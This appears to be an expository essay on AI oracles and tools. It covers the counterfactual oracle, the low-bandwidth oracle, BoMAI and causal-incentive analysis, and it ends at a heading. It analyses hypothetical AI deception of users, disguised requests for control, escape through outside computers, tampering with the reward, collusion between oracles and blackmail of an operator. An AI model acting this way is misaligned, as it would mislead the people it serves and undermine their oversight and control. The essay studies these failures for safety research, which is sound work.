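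LessWrong reader Viliam_Bur gave an example in the thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, and Yudkowsky retold it in a simpler form. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he can't get rid of it and will soon die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that he will believe the report and kill himself. He does, which makes the prediction of his death accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

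Another reader objected that if the patient's death counts as getting rid of the disease, the program was wrong to tell him he would never be rid of it. Viliam_Bur replied that the builders might have asked for an answer that was technically correct and cheap, and this one was both. The objection seems right about the answer's opening words, but the example needs only the prediction of death.

The harm comes from choosing the content and presentation together, based on what will be true after the patient reads them. A reader in the same thread thought that a tool would normally make the two choices separately, and that the lethal behaviour would occur only if someone specifically programmed it. The reader admitted that the more such details they added to their idea of a tool, the less confident they could be that most powerful AIs would be built that way.

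Programmers could separate predicting the plan's effects from choosing how to report them. The program would first predict what the plan would do if people followed it, and save those predictions. It would then look for a report that brings the user's beliefs close to the saved predictions. Because those predictions would already be fixed, the program would not score a frightening report higher for causing what it describes.

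The builders would still have to decide which consequences are relevant, since any action has too many to report. Suppose the program scores a report on a dam by how many of 100 consequences the user would understand after reading it. A report that explains 99 of them, but omits that the reservoir will flood a village, scores 99%. The builders can give the village more weight, but setting such weights for every possible plan means writing down most of what people care about.

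They might instead score a report by how well things turn out after the user reads it. A false report can then score higher than a true one. If the health officer would pay for bed nets only if she expected them to prevent 9,000 cases of malaria, the program scores higher by reporting 9,000 than by reporting the 4,000 it predicts. She might forgive the deception if the nets really were the best choice, but the program judges what is best by the formal criterion she gave it, and she wanted a report partly so that she could notice mistakes in that criterion. If the program deceives her whenever this raises the score, she can't rely on the report to reveal those mistakes.

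Scoring the report by the user's happiness is worse. Yudkowsky thought this would push the program to convince the user to take drugs. A less extreme program would leave out bad news or flatter the user, and people have since observed flattery in systems trained on human approval.

Armstrong considered judging a summary by whether people in the future would agree that it was good. He wrote that, depending on how the builders define agreement, the top plan could be to kill everyone and summarise this as curing everyone. That plan meets the standard if agreement means that nobody objects. Another plan that meets it is to turn the AI into an agent that takes over the world and rewires people's minds until they approve of the summary. Asking people before they carry out the plan would rule out both of these plans, but they could then judge only whether the summary sounded good.

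He thought every standard that depends on people's reactions to the summary has this weakness. Builders can avoid it by defining a good summary without mentioning reactions, but then whatever they leave out gets no protection. His examples were human autonomy and the value of spending time with genuine equals. Another standard he mentioned was the judgement of a hypothetical human outside the universe who could see the whole future. No plan could drug or rewire that person, but the builders would have to specify what the person values.

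The builders also can't find a good standard by having the AI produce several summaries and picking the best, because they don't know the plan being summarised. They can practise on small problems, where people can read the full plan, but a method that works on twenty steps may fail on a plan that affects the whole future of humanity. Armstrong last suggested spot-checks, which he considered better than nothing but not much of a safeguard. If ten of the 10,000 steps are harmful and an inspector reads 200 at random, the chance of seeing at least one harmful step is about 18%, and the inspector would still have to recognise it as harmful.

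He concluded that summarising is nearly the whole problem, and that the standard for summaries replaces the carefully designed utility function an agent would need. This conclusion groups together very different failures. A program that explains 99 consequences and misses the village has given bad advice, but it didn't choose the omission for its effect on the reader, as the program that promised 9,000 cases chose its falsehood.

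### Ranking plans and ranking outputs

Readers of *Tools versus agents* worked out where this difference comes from. One described Armstrong's tool as an oracle asked to propose plans, and noted that the effects of a proposal depend mainly on how the oracle's operators judge it. Another answered that a tool only has to report correctly which plans score highest, and isn't trying to produce an output that maximises anything. They gradually realised they had been describing different programs, and one suggested a bridge as a test case.

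The health officer's program gave different advice depending on whether it ranked plans by what would happen if people carried them out (the plan rule) or ranked outputs by what would happen once people saw them (the output rule). The difference becomes more serious when the program can also choose its words.

In this invented example, a town council asks a program to propose a bridge that is sturdy and quick to build. Bridge A scores 95 points on those criteria and bridge B scores 70. The program may propose only one, and a refusal scores zero. If the program describes its proposal plainly, the council has a 30% chance of accepting A and a 90% chance of accepting B.

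The plan rule selects A because 95 is more than 70. The output rule multiplies each value by the chance of acceptance, which gives 28.5 for A and 63 for B, and selects B. So far the output rule seems sensible, since a human consultant would also hesitate to propose a bridge that the council will probably reject.

Now suppose the program finds a seductive description of A that raises its chance of acceptance to 99%.

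| Output | Value if built | Chance of acceptance | Score under the plan rule | Score under the output rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, described plainly | 95 | 30% | 95 | 28.5 |
| B, described plainly | 70 | 90% | 70 | 63 |
| A, described seductively | 95 | 99% | 95 | 94.05 |

Under the output rule, the seductive version of A scores highest by a wide margin. Each extra percentage point of acceptance for A adds 0.95 points, and any description that gets A accepted more than about 66% of the time outscores the plain proposal of B. Under the plan rule, the wording of A doesn't affect its score, so the program gains nothing from persuasion. Something else, such as a fixed template, has to determine the wording.

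The council may have had a good reason to dislike A. Perhaps A would mean demolishing forty homes, which the program's score doesn't include because the council asked only about sturdiness and speed. The low chance of acceptance would then be evidence that the score is missing something. A program that follows the output rule treats the council's reluctance as an obstacle, and the most effective wording may be one that never mentions the homes.

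Offering a choice of plans doesn't remove the problem, because the description of one plan affects how appealing the other looks. Suppose the council sees honest descriptions of both bridges and picks A 25% of the time, B 70% of the time and neither 5% of the time. The output rule gives that list 72.75 points. If the program makes B sound ugly, so that the council picks A 85% of the time and B 10%, the list scores 87.75.

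### Plans that nobody would stop

The output rule has one advantage. A commenter on Armstrong's post observed that taking the operators' reactions into account might make the program's proposals more reasonable, because proposing to kill everyone would be pointless if the operators were certain to refuse. The plan rule doesn't filter out such plans. A program that follows it and is asked to prevent human suffering might print a long list of ways to kill or lobotomise everybody, with the good plans so far down that nobody reaches them.

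Armstrong thought even that list would be useful. The users could see that the program had misunderstood them, correct it and try again, perhaps several times, until an acceptable plan came near the top. This works only if they can understand the options and read the list safely.

He also described a plan to kill named people one after another. An agent could start carrying it out, but he argued that a tool couldn't propose it, because its users would become suspicious after the first two deaths and stop, and the plan would fail. The tool could therefore produce only plans that people can't stop, or won't want to stop until it is too late. He called these plans "ultimately seductive to the human race."

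This part of his argument assumes the output rule, or at least a program that predicts when people will lose their nerve. Under the plan rule, the program scores the killings as though people would carry them all out, so the plan could appear on the list. His list of massacres and his claim that a tool couldn't propose the killings therefore seem to describe two different programs. The filter that removes obviously terrible plans also favours plans that are terrible in less obvious ways.

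The plan rule isn't simple to write, either, because it depends on what would happen if people followed a plan that they may never follow. Armstrong noted that nobody had a satisfactory general theory of such "what if" questions. If the program predicts that people will reject a plan, and its score counts only what actually happens, it can describe that plan in any way without affecting the score. He also worried that a program which keeps revising its list in response to readers' expected reactions might settle only on a list with a single irresistible plan. A commenter replied that agents need such a theory as much as tools do, so the difficulty doesn't favour either. Armstrong mostly agreed, but thought there might be extra risk in printing plans that the program predicts nobody will use.

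A comment on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* raised another possible mistake, in which the program infers things about the world from the fact that people eventually take an action. Suppose a suspension bridge is worth 95 points to the three councils in ten that can afford to maintain it and 40 to the rest. If every council built one, the average value would be 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40 = 56.5, which is less than B's 70. But if only the councils that can afford the maintenance ever build one, every suspension bridge that exists is worth 95. A program that scores the bridge by how things went where people built it, rather than how they would go if this council built it, will wrongly recommend it to councils that can't afford it, even though the program has no reason to mislead them.

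### When the best plan is to put the AI in charge

Armstrong thought the best plans would tend to rely on the tool itself. In 2012 he expected the top of every list of plans to include options such as creating an AI with the desired motivations, or hacking the tool out of its restrictions. In *Tools want to become agents*, he added that the tool might be motivated to hide this part of its plan from people, depending on how they had programmed its preferences.

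How much this matters depends on the ranking rule. Suppose that giving the program control of the bridge contractors' accounts until the work is finished would be worth 98 points, because the program could react to delays faster than the council. Under the plan rule, this plan ranks first, above both bridges. If the summary is honest, the council learns that the plan hands over the accounts, and it can refuse and ask for the next plan. Refusal doesn't lower the plan's score, because the ranking never included the chance of acceptance.

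Under the output rule, an open request for the accounts might have a 10% chance of acceptance and score only 9.8 points. If the program can describe the same arrangement as "automatic scheduling" and get it accepted 97% of the time, the plan scores about 95, slightly more than the seductive version of A. The disguise raises the score of a plan that happens to free the program, so the program could choose it without any wish for freedom.

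One reader of the 2014 post thought an effective AI would be too single-minded to be sneaky. Asked for the most efficient way to cure cancer, it might correctly answer that people should remove its restrictions and tell it to cure cancer. The reader argued that it would never propose a complicated genetic treatment that secretly made people obey it, because that is a much less effective way to cure cancer. This argument is sound under the plan rule, where a disguise only adds work, but under the output rule a disguise can be worth the extra work because the direct request will probably fail.

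Another reader argued that tools are passive by default, and that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would be disobeying if it created another agent to pursue the task. Armstrong answered that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop can still suggest a plan that turns it into an agent. He added that telling the current program to stop is different from telling it to have as little effect as possible on the future. The reader saw no problem to solve, since Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks for the route to Tunbridge Wells.

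Both have a point, but about different tasks. A route planner only chooses among roads, so it can't propose that it drive the car. A program asked which of three finished bridge designs is the sturdiest will name one of the three. Armstrong's plan can be the best option only if the program may propose how the work is carried out, and if the work takes long enough for supervision to improve it. Much of what people would want from a superintelligent adviser meets both conditions, but this falls slightly short of Armstrong's "almost any goal".

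When a critic pressed him for details, Armstrong said he could certainly define a tool and an agent, set up a toy situation, and show that the tool's top plan is to become the agent. He thought working out how far the toy example applies to the real world would be a much longer project. The critic thought future tools would probably grow out of earlier tools that hadn't turned themselves into agents, and asked why anyone should expect a sudden change.

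The council's power to refuse also has limits, even with an honest program. If the program ends up in charge only because of how steps 2,000 and 7,000 interact, a ten-line summary could leave that out even if the program isn't trying to hide anything. The plan rule gives it no reason either to hide that fact or to highlight it. The council could ask separately how much control each plan would leave with the program. It would also need to keep asking because, as one commenter suggested, people may gradually make a tool more like an agent through changes that each seem like a good idea at the time.

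In 2012 Armstrong concluded that a tool would be only slightly safer than a free agent. When someone asked him to state as a theorem that a powerful enough tool can't be distinguished from an agent, he said he didn't think the theorem was true. He wrote that there was "some daylight" between superintelligent tools and agents, but not nearly as much as between an oracle and an AI that governs. The bridge example suggests that the gap between tools and agents is wider than this under the plan rule, provided the summary is honest, and very small under the output rule.

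### Can users see which rule the program follows?

A commenter named jacob_cannell thought Armstrong had criticized a different machine from the one Karnofsky proposed. Armstrong's tool makes long chains of inferences that its operators can't see, while Karnofsky seemed to have in mind something transparent and much less powerful. The commenter pointed out that many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form that people could read, so programmers could follow and correct their planning. Programmers could even record the inner monologue of a design modelled on the brain. If an AI became too fast or complex for people to monitor, they could monitor a simpler AI that monitored it.

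Another commenter gave the example of a spam filter. Nobody can make sense of all its numbers, but people know why the method works and what to adjust. A reply pointed out that almost everything more advanced is harder to understand. For instance, a support vector machine learns to separate spam from other mail by solving a well-understood mathematical problem, but the boundary it finds may be far too complicated to describe.

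People can understand a method without understanding its results. To learn whether a tool has an incentive to persuade them, they mostly need to understand the method. If programmers wrote the scoring rule by hand, people can check whether the chance of acceptance appears anywhere in it, even if they can't follow the program's reasoning about bridges. They can't make that check if a training process produced the rule, because nobody wrote down what the system scores.

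The chain of monitors doesn't solve the original problem. Each monitor has to report to the next, and the last to a person, so every link needs a standard for a good report. If each of five links independently passes on the important facts 95% of the time, the person receives all of them about 77% of the time.

### An oracle that knows only mathematics

Another way to prevent persuasion is to build an oracle with no knowledge of people. In the comments on *Tools versus agents*, a reader proposed an AI whose goal is to prove or disprove a mathematical statement from a given set of axioms as quickly as possible. It has access to its own source code and to a simulated computer on which it can design and run any program. After each problem, its operators restore it to its initial state.

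This is a goal-directed oracle, and the reader deliberately gave it what it would need for runaway self-improvement. The suggested utility function is

U = 1 / T,

where T is the time until it produces the correct output, counted in cycles of the simulated computer. The reader thought it was safe because it knows nothing about the outside world except what it could infer from the axioms, the statement, the description of an ideal computer and its own code. Enormously many different worlds could contain those things, and it would have no grounds for preferring one of them. Resetting it prevents it from collecting clues from one problem to the next.

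Most of the argument for escape fails here. The oracle can't plan to use computers it doesn't know exist. Faster hardware wouldn't help it, because a proof that takes a trillion cycles gives U = 10⁻¹² whether those cycles last a second or a year. It also can't choose a proof for its effect on a reader, since its picture of the world contains no readers. People don't have to trust its summary, because a simple program can check a formal proof line by line.

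The design depends on that checker. If a flaw lets a false proof pass after a thousand cycles, it scores a billion times better than a genuine proof that takes a trillion. The oracle could find such a flaw without knowing anything about people, much as Omohundro's chess robot could raise the number in its register without playing. The source code may also contain some evidence about the people who wrote it, though probably not much.

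The main objection was that such an oracle would have limited uses. A commenter who had proposed similar sealed simulations argued that results in abstract mathematics would be useful but wouldn't change the world. The commenter thought systems that knew some physics but nothing about the Earth could solve all kinds of engineering problems, but might become very dangerous once someone gave them enough detail about the planet and its people.

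The reader who proposed the oracle answered that abstract mathematics could be immensely useful by itself, and that physics at its lowest level is indistinguishable from mathematics. The reader added that the oracle's main purpose would be to let people safely study how a very intelligent system behaves. The commenter objected that useful physics is the small part of mathematics that describes this particular universe, so teaching it to the oracle would reveal which universe the oracle is in.

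The engineers could write down the span, the loads and the strength of the steel as axioms, and the oracle could prove that bridge A will stand. It couldn't work out whether the town would be better off with A or B, because that depends on the forty homes and the people in them. Its proof might also run to a million lines that no councillor could follow. The oracle would need to know something about councillors to explain the proof in terms they understand.

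## Goals under which escape or influence gains nothing

An oracle that advises people about bridges or banks has to know something about people, so its builders can't rely on its ignorance to prevent manipulation. They can instead try to give it a goal under which neither manipulation nor escape would raise its score. To judge such proposals, we need a way to work out what a machine with a given goal would have an incentive to influence.

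### Following the arrows

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a test based on causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first directly affects the second. One item is the system's decision and another is its utility, which for an oracle is its score. *Agent Incentives* proves that the system can have an "instrumental control incentive" on an item X only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and then from X to the score.

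For an ordinary oracle that forecasts bank runs, one path is

answer → what depositors do → whether there is a run → score.

Another arrow goes directly from the answer to the score, because the score compares the answer with the event. The depositors are on a path from the answer to the score, so the oracle may have reason to influence them.

The definition behind the test compares the expected score of the oracle's best answer with the expected score the same answer would get if X alone reacted as though the oracle had said something else. In the earlier example, where a forecast q makes the chance of a run 0.1 + 0.8q, one of the best-scoring forecasts is 0, with an expected squared error of 0.10. If depositors reacted as though the oracle had announced 0.5, the chance of a run would rise to 0.5, and so would the expected squared error. The forecast of 1 gives the same two errors. The oracle's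 score therefore depends on how its answer affects depositors, so it has an incentive to control them.

An oracle has this kind of incentive only if its answers can affect something that in turn affects its score. A bank's cash reserves affect the chance of a run, and the oracle might score better if every bank had huge reserves. But if its answers can't change the reserves, it has no such incentive. An earlier definition would have counted the reserves anyway, and *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised it for including events that an agent can't feasibly bring about.

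A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If the oracle's forecast is q and the chance of a bank run is 0.4 + 0.2q, its best forecast is 0.5, and the squared error is then 0.25 whether or not there is a run. The path through the depositors still exists, but the oracle gains nothing from it. The test also can't measure how strong an incentive is, and it misses any influence left out of the diagram.

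That last limit is important for oracles, because printing an answer is not the only thing an oracle does. It also runs calculations first, which may give it other ways to raise its score:

- what it runs → outside computers → accuracy of the answer → score
- what it runs → the machine that records the score → score

A goal that removes the reason to influence readers might leave both of these paths in place.

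For some questions, readers' reactions have no effect on whether an answer is correct. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of theorem proving, where nobody's reaction affects whether a proof is valid. For other questions, the builders have to remove the link between people's reactions and the system's score. *Agent Incentives* illustrates this with a system that recommends posts and scores a point for each click. The system has an incentive to change users' opinions, since emotional users may click more predictably. The builders could instead score it on the clicks that a separately trained model predicts for each post. Changing the real user's opinions would then not raise the score, provided that the model predicts what the user would have clicked on before the earlier posts had any effect.

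### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to do the same for an oracle that forecasts real events. They assume a worst case in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, the oracle can find that answer, and release would give it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then give that answer.

The builders could switch the machine off before anyone reads its answer and never score it. It would then have no reason to manipulate anybody, but no reason to be right either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle keeps a reason to be right by hiding a few of the answers:

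1. Someone asks about a quantity that an automatic system can check later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer.
3. A random device decides, with some small probability h, to hide the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. After an erasure, the automatic system waits for the event and scores the answer against it.
5. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

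The expected score of an answer a is therefore

h × (expected score of a when nobody reads it) + (1 − h) × 0.

The second term is zero whatever the oracle says. In the first term, the answer can't affect the event because nobody has seen it. Proper scoring rules require this, so the oracle does best by honestly reporting what it expects to happen if its answer stays hidden.

Suppose an oracle forecasts runs at 1,000 similar banks, and each forecast has a 1% chance of being hidden. About ten forecasts will stay hidden, and the other 990 or so will appear in the newspaper. Suppose also that 30% of these banks have a run when nobody publishes a forecast, and that a published forecast of q makes the chance of a run 0.1 + 0.8q, as before. Each scored forecast earns 1 minus its squared error.

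| Forecast for every bank | Ordinary oracle: expected total, all answers read and scored | Counterfactual oracle: expected total, only hidden answers scored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 7.0 |
| 0.30 | 774 | 7.9 |
| 0.50 | 750 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 900 | 3.0 |

The ordinary oracle gains 126 points by announcing 0 instead of 0.30, because the announcement calms depositors and makes the banks more predictable. The counterfactual oracle loses 0.9 points by doing the same. Announcing 0 would still calm depositors at the other 990 banks, but the oracle earns no points for those forecasts.

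*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains this with two diagrams. In the first, people read the answer, and no arrow runs from the answer to the score, which is always zero. In the second, the answer stays hidden, and no arrow runs from it to the world. The oracle therefore can't influence events through its answer when doing so could raise its score. An answer meant to persuade someone to open the box would earn nothing if people read it, and if it stayed hidden, the automatic system would score it as a bad forecast.

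The oracle must not be able to influence the random device. With the scores in the table, a hidden answer earns more points than a published one, so an oracle that could influence the device would make it hide more answers. If the score were minus the squared error, hidden answers would lose points, and the oracle would have an incentive to get all its answers published.

Even when everything works, the published answers are slightly wrong. The honest forecast of 0.30 is the chance of a run if nobody sees the forecast, and publishing it raises that chance to 0.34. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on a stronger version of this effect. It predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, which were the whole numbers from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the prediction. When a prediction was published, the company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The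 network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For example, it correctly predicted 25 for a company that would have made 25 if the prediction had stayed hidden, but after publication the company made 32.5.

When people ask for a warning, they want to know what would happen if nobody heard it, for example that a bank would fail. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle to identify future risks hopes the predictions will turn out false because people acted on them.

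### The cost in lost feedback

With h at 1%, ten of every thousand answers are hidden from users, and the oracle gets feedback only on those ten. If it needs 500 scored examples to learn a task, people have to ask it about 50,000 questions. Raising h to 10% cuts this to about 5,000 but hides a tenth of the answers.

A commenter in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, a LessWrong discussion, worried that a learning system would treat the zero rewards it gets when people read its answers as information about those answers, and so never learn the right thing. Someone replied that the builders could skip the learning step whenever people read the answer, and the commenter agreed that this would solve the problem.

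*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the resulting system in machine-learning terms. The oracle keeps learning from a random sample of its questions while people use it, and its answers can't influence the correct answers it learns from. Since the random choice comes after the oracle has answered, the oracle can't treat the scored questions differently from the rest. This gives it some protection if the world changes after its initial training.

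In the variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, answers are erased only in the "planning world", a model the oracle uses to choose its answer, so people could read every answer. The oracle's forecasts would presumably be only as good as that model's representation of a world without those forecasts.

### Escape and tampering before the answer

Even with its answers hidden, the oracle could still gain from using outside computers, because more computing power would make its forecasts more accurate, including the hidden ones that count toward its score. The earlier threshold for an escape attempt also stays the same, because the design multiplies the expected scores inside and outside the box by the same factor, h, which cancels out.

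Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a perfect box, in which the AI can affect the world only through its answers. But a critic in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* noted that the AI needs at least a little time to think before it answers, and might use that time to copy itself elsewhere. The critic would have preferred an oracle that wants to answer questions "without becoming more able to answer questions".

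The counterfactual design may even strengthen the oracle's motive to tamper with its score. Suppose the oracle's goal is to maximize the number in a memory cell, and tampering would set that number to 1 whether or not people read the answer. The counterfactual oracle has an expected score of only about 0.0079 per question from honest forecasting, so if a failed attempt scores 0, tampering has a higher expected score whenever its chance of success is above about 0.8%. An ordinary oracle that can get 0.90 by calming depositors would need a chance above 90%. Multiplying the scores of hidden answers by 100 doesn't help if the oracle can also write a number 100 times larger into the cell.

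Alex Turner, lead author of the theorems on power-seeking, responded to Dai's post that the oracle might tamper with the physical machine that computes the score. Dai replied that the builders could store the answer in a memory buffer and compare it with the true outcome by a very simple calculation, which would leave much less to attack than a human judge would. In the example, this defence has to make the chance of successful tampering very small, and smaller than for an ordinary oracle.

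Dai then considered an oracle that cares about the real difference between its forecast and the outcome, not the recorded score. It would have no reason to alter the memory cell, but it could still reduce the difference by breaking out and changing the outcome. An oracle that had forecast a run could cause one. Dai concluded that builders need a machine that minimises its error while treating the outcome as beyond its influence, even when it isn't. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and doubted that training would easily produce it.

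*Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* criticizes such proposals for depending on out-engineering a superintelligence. When someone answered that this describes AI safety as a whole, the critic replied that a good proposal should contain some insight that makes the machine less likely to work against its builders. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer such an insight about influence through readers, since an oracle with this goal gains nothing by influencing them, however clever it is. They rely on the quality of the engineering to deal with tampering and outside computers.

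### Other oracles and hostile graders

An erasure also fails if somebody else publishes a similar forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question and reading its answer when the first oracle's answer stays hidden. The first oracle might foresee this and forecast the world in which people read the second answer.

A single laboratory can follow this rule, but rival companies may not. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that different groups' oracles would learn from one another's published answers and eventually make manipulative predictions, unless the groups agreed to hide their answers at the same time. Dai vaguely agreed but asked for a specific example.

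The banks provide one. Suppose two newspapers have identical counterfactual oracles, and each hides 1% of its forecasts independently. When one newspaper's forecast stays hidden, depositors nearly always read the other's. The hidden oracle should therefore expect a run with probability

0.99 × (0.1 + 0.8q) + 0.01 × 0.30,

where q is the other newspaper's forecast. If each oracle keeps adjusting to the other, both settle at about 0.49, instead of the 0.30 that would be right for a world without forecasts. Neither oracle gains anything by frightening depositors, but they still end up publishing a self-fulfilling prediction. If both newspapers used the same random draw, both forecasts would stay hidden together and both oracles would announce 0.30.

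Dai also described how someone else's incentives could corrupt the answers. Suppose the oracle predicts that a hostile group will control the scoring machine by the time a hidden forecast is scored. Its best strategy is then to give whatever answer the group will reward. The group can reward answers that would help it take power in the other 99% of cases, when people read them. The oracle doesn't care whether the group succeeds, so analyzing the oracle's own incentives would not reveal the danger. For this and other reasons, Dai thought *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* was wrong or misleading to call its designs safe.

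### Questions nobody can score without acting on them

A counterfactual oracle can learn only from questions whose answers can still be checked when its reply is erased before anyone reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if someone asks whether a medical treatment works, people have to test the treatment even when they never see the oracle's reply. If they would test it only after an encouraging reply, there would be no test result for scoring the erased ones.

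Armstrong suggested a way around this in *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask his two kinds of oracle. Someone deciding which research team to fund can promise that, if the answer stays hidden, they will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare them. They ask which team the oracle expects to beat its rival most consistently. The promise makes the question answerable, but they must actually fund the two teams if the answer stays hidden. With 50 teams, a random pair includes any particular team 4% of the time, so the oracle would also learn slowly about each one.

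According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done a difficult task themselves. After an erasure, people would have to do the task so that the automatic system could compare their result with the oracle's answer. If the chance of erasure, h, were 1%, people would do ten tasks out of a thousand and get usable answers to the other 990.

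### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The builders write a list of permitted answers and check that none of them could lead to the oracle's release. The oracle would still prefer an answer that sets it free, but it can choose only from this list.

In their example, the list consists of companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. The reward depends on the rank r of the chosen company at the end of the week:

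(number of companies − r) / (number of companies − 1).

With five companies, choosing the best performer scores 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. A program can read the closing prices and calculate the score without a human judge. Armstrong reminded entrants to his contest that every question, for either design, needed an automatic way to check the answer.

Under this design, the oracle's answer can still affect its score, because investors who read the answer make trades that affect the prices used for scoring. Suppose that if the oracle stays silent, company A has a 50% chance of doing best, B 30% and C 20%. If naming a company raises its chance by ten percentage points, the oracle still does best by naming A. But if C is so small that a recommendation would raise its chance to 70%, the oracle names C, helping to cause the result it was supposed to predict.

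Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. They recommend asking only such questions, or questions whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer. To follow this advice, the questioner has to know roughly how people will react to the answer. The danger is greatest where an answer can turn an unlikely outcome into a likely one.

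The short list also protects people less if they combine answers. Suppose the builders trust any five-bit message, of which there are 32, but need to choose among 1,024 options. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can't check the first half until they have the second, the two oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message and share the benefit of escaping. The builders would then have to examine all 1,024 combinations instead of 32 messages. If they can check and reward the first half separately, and shut down the first oracle before asking for the second half, the first oracle has no opportunity to do this.

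A single oracle that cares about its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle care only about the reward for its next answer.

Because the low-bandwidth oracle is scored on answers that people read, it can handle some questions that are difficult for the counterfactual oracle. To find a promising research project, the builders can fund the project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its pick does. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* even allows people to judge the difference subjectively. The oracle could then gain by influencing the judge, though it has little chance of doing so if it can only pick a project from a list. A larger risk is that the chosen project does better because talented people join it once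 they hear that the oracle picked it.

The list also doesn't restrict what the machine does while choosing an item, so outside computers would be just as useful to it as to an ordinary oracle. The machine has less reason than the counterfactual oracle to tamper with its score, because every honest answer counts. If it expects 0.8 from an honest answer, 1 from successful tampering, and nothing from a failed attempt, tampering is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 80%.

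### Goals that end with the episode

Limiting the goal to one answer at a time removes many reasons to escape. But a machine with a network connection and an hour to answer could still rent computers in that time. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to prevent this by combining a short-lived goal with a sealed room.

In the BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) design, a human operator sits in a room with the computer. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. There is also a time limit. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the total reward for the current episode only.

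The arrows show why this should work. BoMAI's text can affect the operator, who can affect the outside world after leaving the room. But by then BoMAI will have received all its rewards for the episode, so no arrow leads from the outside world back to them. Persuading the operator to build it a larger computer would help only in later episodes, and BoMAI doesn't choose its current actions to increase its rewards in those episodes.

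This depends on BoMAI learning the right beliefs about its situation. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, BoMAI might believe that its reward is whatever the operator types, or that its reward is whatever a certain memory cell in the computer contains. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both theories fit everything BoMAI has seen. Under the second theory, BoMAI might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the cell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that BoMAI could still behave in worrying ways even if the diagram of its setup looks reassuring.

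To address this, BoMAI gives more initial weight to theories that need less memory to predict the rewards during an episode. A theory can predict what the operator will type by tracking only the room and treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens. A theory in which outside events affect the reward must also track those events, which takes more memory. BoMAI multiplies a theory's initial weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for each cell of memory the theory uses during an episode. If β is 0.1, a theory that needs ten more cells than another starts with a ten-billionth of the other's weight, other things being equal.

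Cohen and colleagues call a theory benign if, roughly, under that theory the actions in an episode can't affect that episode's rewards through the outside world. Their main safety theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign theories from some episode onwards approaches 1. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. The mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from them, and less often over time.

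The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the theories BoMAI considers. To guarantee this, BoMAI has to consider something like every computable theory, which makes it impossible to run in practice.
- Any theory that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues support this with data on game-playing programs, where the better performers used more memory in larger environments. That supports the general idea that larger things take more memory to model, but it falls well short of a proof.
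- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and the room really is sealed.

The theorem also doesn't specify how many episodes BoMAI needs before it becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) restates the result and still offers only informal claims about this early period. A smaller β strengthens the eventual guarantee but also favours crude theories that use very little memory, so BoMAI would presumably take longer to learn.

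### The operator inside the room

The design deliberately lets BoMAI's text affect its reward only through the operator's opinion. BoMAI therefore gains from influencing the operator, who judges its answers, but gains nothing from power over the outside world. When asked for a solution, BoMAI has reason to give a convincing one, and correctness helps only as far as the operator can recognise it.

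Cohen and colleagues consider this a nuisance rather than a danger because people can keep trying. If a solution turns out to be faulty, a team can use what it learned about the problem to get a new proposal, then ask in the next episode for the best argument that it will fail. This reply works when people can discover a fault before it does much harm. BoMAI has no reason to make its mistakes harmful, but it also has no reason to avoid harm after the door opens.

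"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence", the paper that proposes BoMAI, treats blackmail as a more serious concern. BoMAI could threaten to cause a disaster outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards. The paper answers that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can make the threat empty by leaving the room and doing nothing. This seems right if the operator does nothing, but it is less reassuring if the operator also has to carry out the advice the episode was meant to produce, because BoMAI could hide the harmful step in that advice.

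### Shutdown and later copies

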